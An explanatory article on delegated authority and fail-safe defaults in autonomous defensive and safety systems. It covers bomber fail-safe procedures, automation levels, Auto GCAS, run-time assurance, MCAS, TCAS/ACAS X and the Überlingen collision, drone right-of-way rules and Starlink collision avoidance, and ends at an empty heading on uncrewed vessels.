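# Delegated authority and fail-safe abstention in autonomous defensive systems

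## What do delegated authority and fail-safe abstention mean?

Autonomous defensive systems are machines that protect a ship, base, aircraft, satellite or group of uncrewed vehicles against threats that can arrive faster than people can decide. Their designers have to settle beforehand what the machine may do without asking anyone, and what it does when it is unsure, lacks permission or has lost its radio link. Delegated authority is permission that a person gives the machine in advance to take a defined kind of action, within stated limits, without a new human decision each time. Fail-safe abstention means that when the machine is unsure, lacks permission or has lost its link, it holds back or hands the decision to a person, in whatever way its designers expect to do least harm. Governments have official definitions of autonomous weapons, but these questions also arise with ordinary decisions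 about steering.

In a hypothetical case, four uncrewed boats are escorting a frigate when its radar detects an aircraft 40 kilometres away, heading for the ship at 250 metres a second. No one answers the ship's radio calls. Airliners and some missiles cruise at about that speed, so the aircraft could be either. If it keeps that speed, it will be over the ship in 160 seconds.

Several decisions must be made at once. The ship and the boats have to keep steering and stay clear of one another. Staying clear is part of deconfliction, the military term for keeping friendly forces from interfering with each other. The group might turn away. The ship might fire or launch a decoy, a device that gives an incoming missile a false target.

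Steering and keeping the hulls apart are easy to delegate to the machine, because they need constant corrections that no officer could make for five hulls at once. Turning away is a bigger step, but the ship can undo it a minute later. Launching a decoy is harder to delegate. The decoy carries no warhead, but it may draw a missile away from the frigate and towards a passing freighter, and the ship has a limited supply. Firing may kill everyone in the aircraft and can't be undone, so in this example the captain keeps that decision.

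The frigate's computer may well be able to do all five things, but it may not be allowed to. In *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, Alberts (2017) treats automation as what makes a machine capable of acting on its own. Autonomy depends on which decision rights somebody has delegated to the machine and what kind of override that person has kept. A software update can therefore extend the frigate's capability without extending its authority, and the captain can withdraw that authority without any change to the software. Alberts adds that the programs inside networks hold decision rights too, though planners seldom think of them this way. On the frigate, a program that labels the aircraft "unknown" when it could have labelled it "civil" has already made an important decision, though probably nobody on board thinks of it as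 having authority.

Abstention is the system's choice not to take an action it could take. An unarmed boat that doesn't fire is not abstaining, because it has no gun. The system can abstain by holding, or it can defer, which means passing the decision to a person or another decision-maker. A related rule, the fail-safe default, sets what the system does when information, permission or contact is missing.

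"Do nothing" does not work as the default for every action. An escort moving at 30 knots that does nothing will cover more than 900 metres in the next minute on its old heading, perhaps while the frigate turns across its path. Cutting the engine is also a choice, and it leaves a drifting hull in the middle of a manoeuvre. For the gun, doing nothing has a definite meaning, which is that no shot is fired. That protects whoever is in the aircraft but leaves the frigate's crew exposed if the aircraft is attacking. A default is therefore safe for particular people against a particular mistake. Whoever chooses it has to judge which mistake is more likely and which is worse, and on a given day that judgement can be wrong.

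### Where "fail-safe" came from

The phrase got its military meaning from American nuclear bombers in the 1950s. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a study for the US Air Force, dealt with a problem much like the frigate's on a far larger scale. Bombers on the ground were easy to destroy. The planned radar system would give the bases an average of 45 minutes' warning, from the first crossing of the radar boundary to the first bombs, and the evidence in that time would be ambiguous. Waiting for certainty would take too long, but striking on doubtful evidence might start a world war by mistake.

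RAND proposed that an ambiguous warning could justify preparatory steps, up to and including take-off, but not the order to strike. Take-off could count as preparatory because of the fail-safe procedure, under which the bombers would fly to a point fixed in advance and return unless they received an order to continue. Without that procedure, RAND observed, launching the bombers came close to being the final decision. RAND also proposed graduated responses, with fewer false alarms allowed to trigger the costlier steps.

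The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1958, reported that the "go" word had reached 95% of the aircraft in tests. In a real war, the other 5% would have turned back. That was tolerable because, if crews had instead been told to carry on unless recalled, any aircraft with a failed radio could have made a nuclear attack. The memorandum ruled out launching missiles on the same sort of evidence because nobody could recall them.

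The rule covered silence but not a false attack order, such as the one sent by accident in the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*. *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a Time magazine article from the period, reports that crews who received an order to proceed therefore had to check it with their base and then wait for another confirmation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs called the arrangement foolproof, but by the same account no bomber had ever reached its turning point in an alert set off by unidentified radar contacts, so no real alarm had yet tested the rule.

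The aircraft did not enforce it either. Burr (2010), introducing Air Force films for the National Security Archive, a research organisation, cites a former B-52 pilot who wrote that no electronic lock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. The crews had the capability and lacked only the authority. The default was meant to prevent accidental war and did nothing about the hazard of keeping nuclear weapons in the air. In 1966 and 1968 armed B-52s crashed in Spain and Greenland and spilled radioactive debris. Burr also mentions that authority was delegated among people in the same years. A highly secret programme, begun under President Eisenhower, handed down some decisions on nuclear use in advance in case of emergency.

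### Ten levels and four stages

Much of the vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It set out ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later published the version that most people now cite. For the frigate's decoy, the levels are as follows:

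| Level | What happens with the decoy |
|---|---|
| 1 | The officer gets no help, and decides and launches alone |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer launches the decoy if the officer approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the officer a limited time to veto, then launches |
| 7 | The computer launches, then always informs the officer |
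| 8 | The computer launches, and informs the officer only if asked |
| 9 | The computer launches, and itself determines whether to inform the officer |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts on everything and ignores the officer |

For a defensive system, the step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the biggest on the scale. If the officer is too busy or injured to respond, the decoy launches at level 6 but not at level 5. The step matters less for a mechanical arm on the sea bed, where pausing to ask the operator often does little harm beyond the delay. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

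A single autonomy level for the whole frigate can be misleading. Suppose the computer steers at level 10 and handles firing at level 2, where it only lists options. The average is 6. A second ship that steers and fires at level 6 has the same average, but its computer will shoot unless somebody stops it in time. The two ships are not equally autonomous in any sense that matters to the people in the aircraft. Alberts argues more generally that a scale is of practical use for command only if it separates the kinds of decision that people and machines divide between them.

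Even a separate level for each action leaves something out, because a designer can automate the parts of an action to different degrees. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four parts: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Suppose two ships both handle firing at level 5, so an officer must approve every shot. On the first, officers look at the radar track, the civil flight plans and the radio log, and form their own view of what the aircraft is. On the second, software gathers and analyses the information and puts the word "hostile" on a screen beside a button. The second ship's officer is approving a conclusion that nobody could check in 160 seconds, and the software has made most of the decision before the officer decides whether to press the button.

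NASA engineers took this approach when deciding how much to automate in a crewed spacecraft. According to Alberts, they wrote an eight-level scale and filled it in separately for observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the four steps of a military model of decision-making.

Some experimental evidence supports looking at the parts. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a laboratory study with a dynamic control task, automating the selection of options lowered operators' workload and raised their awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the system generated options together than when either did so alone. The sizes of these effects may not carry over from a laboratory task to a ship under threat, but the second result casts doubt on the assumption that sharing a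 task between human and machine is the cautious middle course.

*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* treats the power to switch automation on as a separate authority, which can lie with the person, the computer, or both through mutual suggestion and approval. It cites earlier studies which found that who holds this authority affects performance, awareness and workload, independently of which function the computer takes over. If the frigate's computer can move itself from level 5 to level 6 when the threat looks bad enough, the captain keeps the right to approve each launch only until it does so.

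### Loops, consent and weapons statuses

Military writers more often describe a person's role in terms of a loop. In the common usage, a person is in the loop when the action waits for their decision, on the loop when the machine proceeds while they watch and can step in, and out of the loop when nobody can step in. Definitions vary, however. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, place users in the loop if they have complete control to start or stop the automation, and on the loop if they control only its planning. An officer with a stop button could therefore be in the loop by their definition and on the loop by the common one.

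Two older terms are clearer because they specify what happens if the person doesn't respond. Under management by consent (level 5), the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. Under management by exception (level 6), it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. The bombers' turn-back rule was a form of consent, because they would not attack unless they received an order. Cowen and Williams favour consent because it keeps operators engaged, whereas exception leaves them only reacting and more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. They base this argument on earlier human-factors research, not a new experiment. They also exempt situations in which the time to respond is close to zero but give no figure, so it is unclear whether 160 seconds would qualify. That is ample time to steer round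 an escort, but it may be far too little to work out who is in an aircraft that does not answer.

Under management by exception, a person can veto only what they can follow, so an override depends, as Alberts points out, on monitoring and access to information. If the link to the operator is lost, the same settings leave the machine operating on its own.

Air defence also uses weapons control statuses, which limit the targets a crew may fire at. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* gives the NATO meanings. Under weapons hold, crews may fire only when under attack or formally ordered to. Under weapons tight, they may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

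Weapons tight and weapons free have much the same effect on an aircraft that everyone can identify, but only weapons free lets the ship fire on one that nobody can. Changing the status therefore reverses the default for unknown aircraft without changing any of the ship's sensors or weapons. The status doesn't determine who must approve a shot, so it's hard to predict what the ship will do without knowing both settings. A ship could be at weapons free under management by consent, with an officer approving each engagement, or at weapons tight under management by exception, with the computer firing on whatever it has classed as hostile unless somebody objects.

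The right of self-defence applies under all three statuses. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats it as inherent in every weapons control procedure but leaves open whether it extends to defending others, which special instructions normally specify. This matters for the frigate's uncrewed escort boats, because the crew needs to know before the aircraft attacks one whether it may shoot to defend it.

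## Why can an emergency manoeuvre be left to a machine?

Steering the frigate was easy to delegate because no officer could make all the small corrections in time. The US Air Force has delegated a more drastic manoeuvre on many of its F-16 fighters, which since 2014 have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system takes over the controls without the pilot's approval, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it sharply away from the ground. It may do this while the pilot is conscious and disagrees.

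The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) exists because pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. Some black out in hard turns, some lose track of which way is up, and some fixate on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from the company that developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 26% of Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered a halving of fatal aircraft accidents. According to *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, an Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, the safety council that followed concluded that training had achieved all it was going to. Cockpit warnings had also saved many lives, but the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction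 to an open-source version of the technology, points out that a warning is no use to a pilot too disoriented or distracted to act on it.

### Two seconds in a dive

The aircraft carries a digital map of ground elevations. Software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow through a recovery and compares it with the terrain. While that path clears the ground, the system does nothing, however low the pilot is flying. When the path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear, according to Edwards AFB, the Air Force's test base in California. It then returns control to the pilot. The system acts so late that a conscious pilot who had their bearings would already have reacted (Aviation Today, 2018). The pilot can override the system at any point but doesn't have to do anything for it to work. Lockheed Martin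 describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, came round while the system was levelling the wings, and pulled harder to help it.

Leaving an emergency manoeuvre to a machine is roughly level 7 on the ten-level scale, where the computer acts and then informs the person. The cautious alternative, level 5 (management by consent), would fail, as simple arithmetic shows.

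An F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres a second loses height at 250 × sin 30°, or 125 metres a second. In a 5 g pull, about 1 g counters gravity, which leaves a net 4 g (39 m/s²) to bend the aircraft's path into part of a circle with a radius of v²/a, or about 1,590 metres. Levelling off uses 1,590 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres of height, and takes a little over three seconds.

If the system first waits two seconds for the pilot's consent, the aircraft sinks 250 metres before the recovery begins, which raises the total height loss from 210 metres to 460. The aircraft loses as much height during the wait as during the recovery when the delay reaches v × tan(γ/2)/a, where γ is the dive angle. That delay is 1.7 seconds here, 3.7 seconds in a 60-degree dive and about half a second in a 10-degree one. These figures leave out the roll. If the aircraft starts upside down, it loses up to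 another 125 metres for each second it takes to get upright.

Asking for consent earlier, at 460 metres, would give pilots time to answer, but fighter pilots dive below that height on purpose and would have to answer on many passes when nothing was wrong. An unconscious pilot could not answer at any height.

### Why avoiding the crash comes last

Engineers rank preventing a collision last among the three requirements for Auto GCAS, after doing no harm and not interfering with normal flying. The system's fail-safe default is therefore to abstain. The FAA VAIL Project explains that the software switches itself off if it can't verify the readings that show which way up the aircraft is, because a pull in the wrong direction could fly the aircraft into the ground.

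The paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* defends ranking a pilot's convenience above the pilot's life. The argument is that pilots turn off equipment that keeps interrupting them. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), observe that operators of private aircraft often ignore or disable safety systems that go off needlessly. A system that occasionally acts too late may therefore save more people than one that acts early but is usually switched off.

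LeClair and colleagues also distinguish nuisance activations from unsafe ones. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but wasn't needed, and the pilot can let it finish without coming to harm. An activation is unsafe, however rare, if the pilot has to step in to prevent an accident.

Pulling harder can reduce nuisance activations because it allows a later trigger. According to the paper, certified civil autopilots generally stay below 2 g, which leaves a net pull of about 1 g at most. At that pull, the F-16 would lose at least 850 metres of height in its dive. A light aircraft diving at the same angle at 60 metres a second would lose only about 50 metres, because the loss grows with the square of the speed. Slower aircraft can also turn away from a hill they can't climb over, so the open-source design gives them a choice of climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

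Published counts of the crashes that Auto GCAS has prevented differ slightly. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so today's total may be higher. An interviewee in The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) gives a figure of 15 people, which would match the laboratory's 12 plus the pilots of three F-22s. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, Lockheed Martin counts only one of the F-22 cases as a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counts all three.

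Counting a save means judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. That judgement is easier because the system triggers so late that the pilot has very little time left to act. The accident record also suggests that the system prevents crashes, as the FAA VAIL Project reports no F-16 accident of this type in the eight years or more after installation. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports plans to install the system on the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin will supply Israel with a system of this kind for its F-16s.

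### The general design: run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller when the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses it to illustrate the Simplex architecture, one form of run-time assurance. An unverified complex controller runs the vehicle while a monitor checks for approaching violations and a verified backup controller continuously computes a safe response. A verified switch passes control between the two controllers.

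On the F-16, the pilot is the complex controller. Nobody can prove what a pilot will do next, or yet prove what most large neural networks will do. The Simplex architecture doesn't require such a proof, because engineers have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch, which can be far simpler than the complex controller. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented Simplex as a way to upgrade control software safely while the system was running (cited in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, 2021).

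Let S, the safe set, be every state in which the aircraft is clear of the ground. Let R be the set of states from which the backup, if it took over immediately, would keep the aircraft in S from then on. Under the switching rule, the complex controller may stay in charge only if every state it could reach before the monitor's next check is still in R. Otherwise the backup must take over now.

R is smaller than S. At a height of 200 metres in the example dive, the aircraft is still in S because it hasn't hit anything. But it needs 210 metres to pull out, so it has already left R and the backup can no longer save it. The monitor therefore has to act while the aircraft is still in R. If it checks ten times a second, the aircraft sinks 12.5 metres between checks, so the trigger height has to be at least that far above 210 metres.

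A second escape route enlarges R, because the aircraft is recoverable if either route works. The system can then wait until the last usable route is about to close. The Have ESCAPE thesis aimed to test sets of three and five preplanned routes for heavy aircraft, because software that calculated the best route was too slow to use in flight. LeClair and colleagues report early test data suggesting that a civil system with several routes can keep nuisances low with a much gentler pull than engineers had expected.

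Some researchers replace the abrupt switch with a filter that corrects the controller gradually. A common tool is the control barrier function, which limits how fast a vehicle may approach the edge of the safe set. In a simple version, an aircraft's sink rate in metres a second may not exceed half its height in metres. The 30-degree dive would reach that limit at 250 metres, not far above the height at which the switch would act. A 10-degree dive sinks at only 43 metres a second and needs about 24 metres to pull out, yet the filter would intervene at 87 metres, which would irritate a pilot flying low on purpose. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) argue that earlier research neglected this problem, and they propose an adaptive barrier.

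### When the monitor is wrong

The rule protects the aircraft only if the monitor has the right state, map and model of how the aircraft performs. If the sensors show a 30-degree dive when the real angle is 35 degrees, the recovery needs about 290 metres instead of 210. A monitor with no margin for error will then trigger about 75 metres too late, and every calculation will look normal until it does. A damaged or overloaded F-16 that can manage only a net 3 g will also need about 285 metres, even if every sensor is right.

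*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), written by the head of a company in the field, uses the term "silent failure" for a system that acts with apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world. It describes a conservative remedy, which is to permit an action only if it would be safe in every state consistent with the evidence. If a measured dive angle of 30 degrees could be off by five, the monitor should assume 35 degrees and trigger at 290 metres. This avoids the crash, but the system triggers 75 metres early whenever the reading is correct. As the uncertainty grows, nuisance activations increase until switching the system off becomes the better choice.

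Switching off can also be dangerous, because the fault that makes the system abstain may be the same one that endangers the pilot. In May 2023 an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. Within another 30 seconds, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, both its inertial navigation system and its Auto GCAS had failed. The pilot could not see the horizon, and according to the U.S. Air Force accident report, conflicting instruments left the pilot disoriented and descending. The pilot ejected safely at 710 feet (about 216 metres). Disorientation is one of the conditions Auto GCAS was meant for, but the power failure had disabled the system as well as the instruments.

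A Taiwanese F-16V crashed at night in January 2026 after its navigation system malfunctioned and the pilot became disoriented in cloud. Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash* reports that investigators thought Auto GCAS, which Taiwan was still working to introduce, would not have directly addressed a navigation failure, but still urged the air force to introduce it faster.

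In all these cases the system failed to help, but software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner did harm. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS acted on only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

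The pilots could override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the tailplane motor. But they first had to work out what was wrong amid several misleading warnings, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash. The Ethiopian crew cut the power but then could not move the tailplane back by hand. Such an override is a weak safeguard when the machine can create an emergency faster than the crew can diagnose it.

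In the redesigned version, MCAS compares the two sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. With only two sensors, the software can tell that one is wrong but not which one, so it has no good basis for acting. Abstaining does little harm here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The comparison would still miss a fault that affected both sensors in the same way. Boeing also limited MCAS to one push for each high reading and capped its strength so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

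LeClair and colleagues recommend a similar limit for light aircraft. In their design, the collision software sends its commands through a separate autopilot, which moves the controls only at normal rates no matter what command it receives. They accept that a single fault could still become catastrophic if nobody alerted the pilot in time.

### What makes the delegation defensible

Much of the case for Auto GCAS is that engineers can measure the hazard. Terrain is fixed, so geometry determines whether a flight path will meet it. Most run-time assurance deals with similarly measurable hazards. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes the field's focus on matters such as collisions and staying on the road, and tries to extend it to whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its task. Even that extension uses things a computer can check, such as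 checkpoints, restricted areas and the remaining budget. The frigate's computer has no comparable measurement of whether an unidentified aircraft intends to attack.

The machine also holds control only briefly, for a few seconds in the example dive. Longer takeovers raise harder questions. Garmin's emergency system for light aircraft can fly to an airport and land. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency, when it engaged automatically after cabin pressure fell and landed a twin turboprop near Denver. Loss of pressure can mean the pilots are unconscious, but these two had put on oxygen masks and were awake. They let the system finish because of the surrounding cloud, ice and mountains. The pilot of a diving F-16 does not have time to make that choice.

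An unnecessary pull-up is usually reversible. The pilot regains control a little higher and a few seconds later, and can return to the task. In combat the climb may spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire, and in formation it may bring it close to another aircraft, but it is still a far smaller mistake than shooting down an airliner.

False activations must also be rare, or pilots will switch the system off. The developers' tests produced 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. But the late trigger probably matters as much as the equipment's reliability, because the longer Auto GCAS waits, the more reliably it can predict that the aircraft will otherwise hit the ground. Waiting doesn't help the frigate's captain in the same way, because the captain could hold fire until the unidentified aircraft was 5 kilometres away and still not know who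 was in it.

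## How many vehicles stay out of each other's way without an operator?

Auto GCAS keeps one aircraft away from ground that doesn't move, but vehicles in a group have to avoid one another while all of them are moving. The frigate and its four escort boats form 10 pairs, which one officer could just about watch. A group of n vehicles forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 vehicles form 4,950. An operator who spent one second on each pair would need more than 80 minutes to check them all once.

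Most pairs of vehicles are far apart, and a good design keeps them that way so that few need attention. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection in civil aviation. The first is planning, such as having eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound ones at even altitudes. The second is tactical separation, in which air traffic controllers give instructions or pilots look out for each other. The third is automatic collision avoidance, which handles the remaining conflicts, mostly in the final minute before a possible collision.

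### One climbs, the other descends

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with their transponders. It first alerts the pilots to the traffic. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "descend at 1,500 feet a minute". The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves.

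To choose an advisory, the software extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. It then simulates a climb and a descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond, and picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. Within that direction, it selects the gentlest advisory that gives enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required gap is 400 feet. Levelling off would leave too small a gap and descending at 2,500 feet a minute would be more than necessary, so the software advises descending at 1,500 feet a minute.

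The two aircraft also have to make compatible choices. Suppose they are at the same height, 25 seconds from colliding. After the five-second delay, an aircraft climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute moves about 500 feet in the remaining 20 seconds. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass about 1,000 feet apart, but if both descend, they still collide, about 500 feet lower.

TCAS uses a simple priority rule to keep two aircraft from choosing conflicting manoeuvres. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message, either "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend". The other may then choose any manoeuvre that complies. The address has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to move, but the rule works because both aircraft apply it. According to Katz and colleagues, choosing the best pair of manoeuvres jointly would do better in principle,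 but it takes more computing and communication and handles high uncertainty poorly.

Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one of the two aircraft has it. If both have it and both crews follow their advisories, the reduction is about 62-fold.

### Working out the advisories in advance

TCAS runs on many hand-written if-then rules. As traffic grew, it issued more needless alerts, and changing one rule could affect the others in ways that were hard to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Engineers decide how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out which advisory to give in each situation.

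The underlying model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action taken and chance. For vertical advisories, the state consists of the height difference, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. Chance covers the other aircraft's unpredictable accelerations and the pilot's delay in responding. The model assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

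The expected cost J of taking action a in state s is then

J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost and P is the probability that the next state is s′. The last term is the cost of acting as well as possible from then on. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. It does this long before any flight, so in the air the system only has to look up the costs and choose the action with the lowest cost.

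Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 1 (both numbers are invented). If an advisory would reduce the chance of collision from 0.5% to 0.1%, the average penalty is 5 for staying silent and 1 + 1 = 2 for alerting, so the system alerts. If the reduction is from 0.05% to 0.01%, the average penalty is 0.5 for staying silent and 1.1 for alerting, so the system stays silent. In the real table, the penalty for silence is often even lower, because the system can alert a second later if the risk increases.

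These penalties lead the system to withhold advisories in some useful cases without an explicit rule. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same height but still some way off, the system waits until it is clearer which aircraft will end up above. It also gives no advisory when a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending would help.

The sensors may be wrong about where the other aircraft is, so ACAS X averages the penalty for each action over the possible positions, weighted by their probability. This is less cautious than the worst-case planning that Or describes, but it should produce far fewer needless alerts.

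*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces comparisons that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made in simulation, using a development version of ACAS X. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near mid-air collision | 75 million | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
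| Chance of a near mid-air collision | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Advisories later reversed | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The 54% figure comes from a much smaller set of encounters, in which near-collisions were almost a hundred times as common, so the 17% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary traffic. More impressively, ACAS X improved safety while halving the number of alerts.

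ACAS X still works pair by pair. If several aircraft threaten at once, it looks up how bad each possible manoeuvre would be against each aircraft separately, then picks the manoeuvre whose worst result is least bad. With a threat equally close on either side, it may select no turn at all. That is tolerable in airspace where planning and controllers keep such encounters rare, but in a dense swarm they would be routine.

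### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft were at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late that they were on course to collide and told the Tupolev to descend. The aircraft's onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) then issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out the instruction to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

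The advisories were complementary, as intended, but TCAS calculated them on the assumption that both crews would comply, and it adapted poorly when one did not. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, TCAS advised the Boeing's crew to descend faster 14 seconds after that crew's first advisory, and advised the Tupolev's crew to climb faster eight seconds before the collision. The controller knew nothing of the advisories until the Boeing's crew reported theirs, 13 seconds before impact.

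The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. BFU found that the international and national regulations on TCAS, and the instructions from its manufacturer and the airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Yet the investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, said that following an advisory was the only response the system was designed for. BFU also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, which for years had tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

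Today, pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Controllers must stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft once they learn that it is responding to an advisory. This is reasonable because the TCAS units on the two aircraft have coordinated which way each should go, while a controller may not know that either unit has issued an advisory. Even if the controller usually has better judgement, following the controller can be the wrong choice in the last 30 seconds before a possible collision.

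### Drones and the right of way

Software can handle the planning layer for delivery drones. Before take-off, an operator's computer reserves a volume of airspace for a set time and shares the reservation with other operators. If a new flight would overlap an existing reservation in both space and time, its operator changes the route or the departure time. In 2024 the FAA allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas this way without human observers watching the drones.

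Reservations don't keep drones clear of a helicopter whose pilot doesn't know about the system. Most commercial drones in the United States currently need an individual waiver to fly beyond the operator's sight (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine. Its most contested provision, according to DroneXL (2026), concerns which aircraft must yield. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to yield to drones. The exceptions include flights to and from airports, busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas.

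The proposal would require pilots without a transmitter to yield to drones. This has some logic, because a drone cannot reliably avoid an aircraft that it cannot detect, and a transmitter would solve that problem. But a small drone is very hard to see from a cockpit, so a pilot might never notice it, and the right of way would then do little to protect the drone.

The FAA reopened public comment on this question in January 2026. The government missed the president's 1 February deadline for the final rule, and on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, the rule was still under White House review. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

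### Satellites that move at 3 in 10 million

SpaceX's Starlink satellites already avoid collisions on a scale that no team of operators could manage by hand. SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres to the US communications regulator for the six months to the end of May 2026, or more than 1,100 a day. The company describes the collision avoidance as autonomous.

A Starlink satellite moves when the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. SpaceX gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000, about 330 times higher. A large fleet needs the stricter threshold because small risks add up. If satellites ignored 207,152 encounters that each carried a risk just under 1 in 10,000, the expected number of collisions would be about 21. If each risk were just under 3 in 10 million, it would be about 0.06. Most real encounters are far less risky than 1 in 10,000, so 21 is an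 extreme case. Still, an operator with one satellite can accept a threshold that would be reckless for thousands. A needless manoeuvre also uses only some fuel and adds some wear, whereas a needless TCAS alert makes pilots trust the system less.

The number of manoeuvres is a poor measure of how dangerous orbit has become. Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports nearly 60,000 more manoeuvres than in the previous half-year. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* notes that SpaceX had lowered its threshold for manoeuvring during an earlier rise, which made the figures hard to interpret.

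When two satellites might collide and both can manoeuvre, their operators have to settle which one will move. Under a 2021 agreement with NASA, Starlink satellites move and NASA's spacecraft stay on their predicted paths, so that the two don't dodge into each other. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits on the way to other orbits, that operator is responsible for avoiding a collision early on, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. Starlink still has time to move if the other operator does nothing or too little.

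### Vessels with nobody aboard

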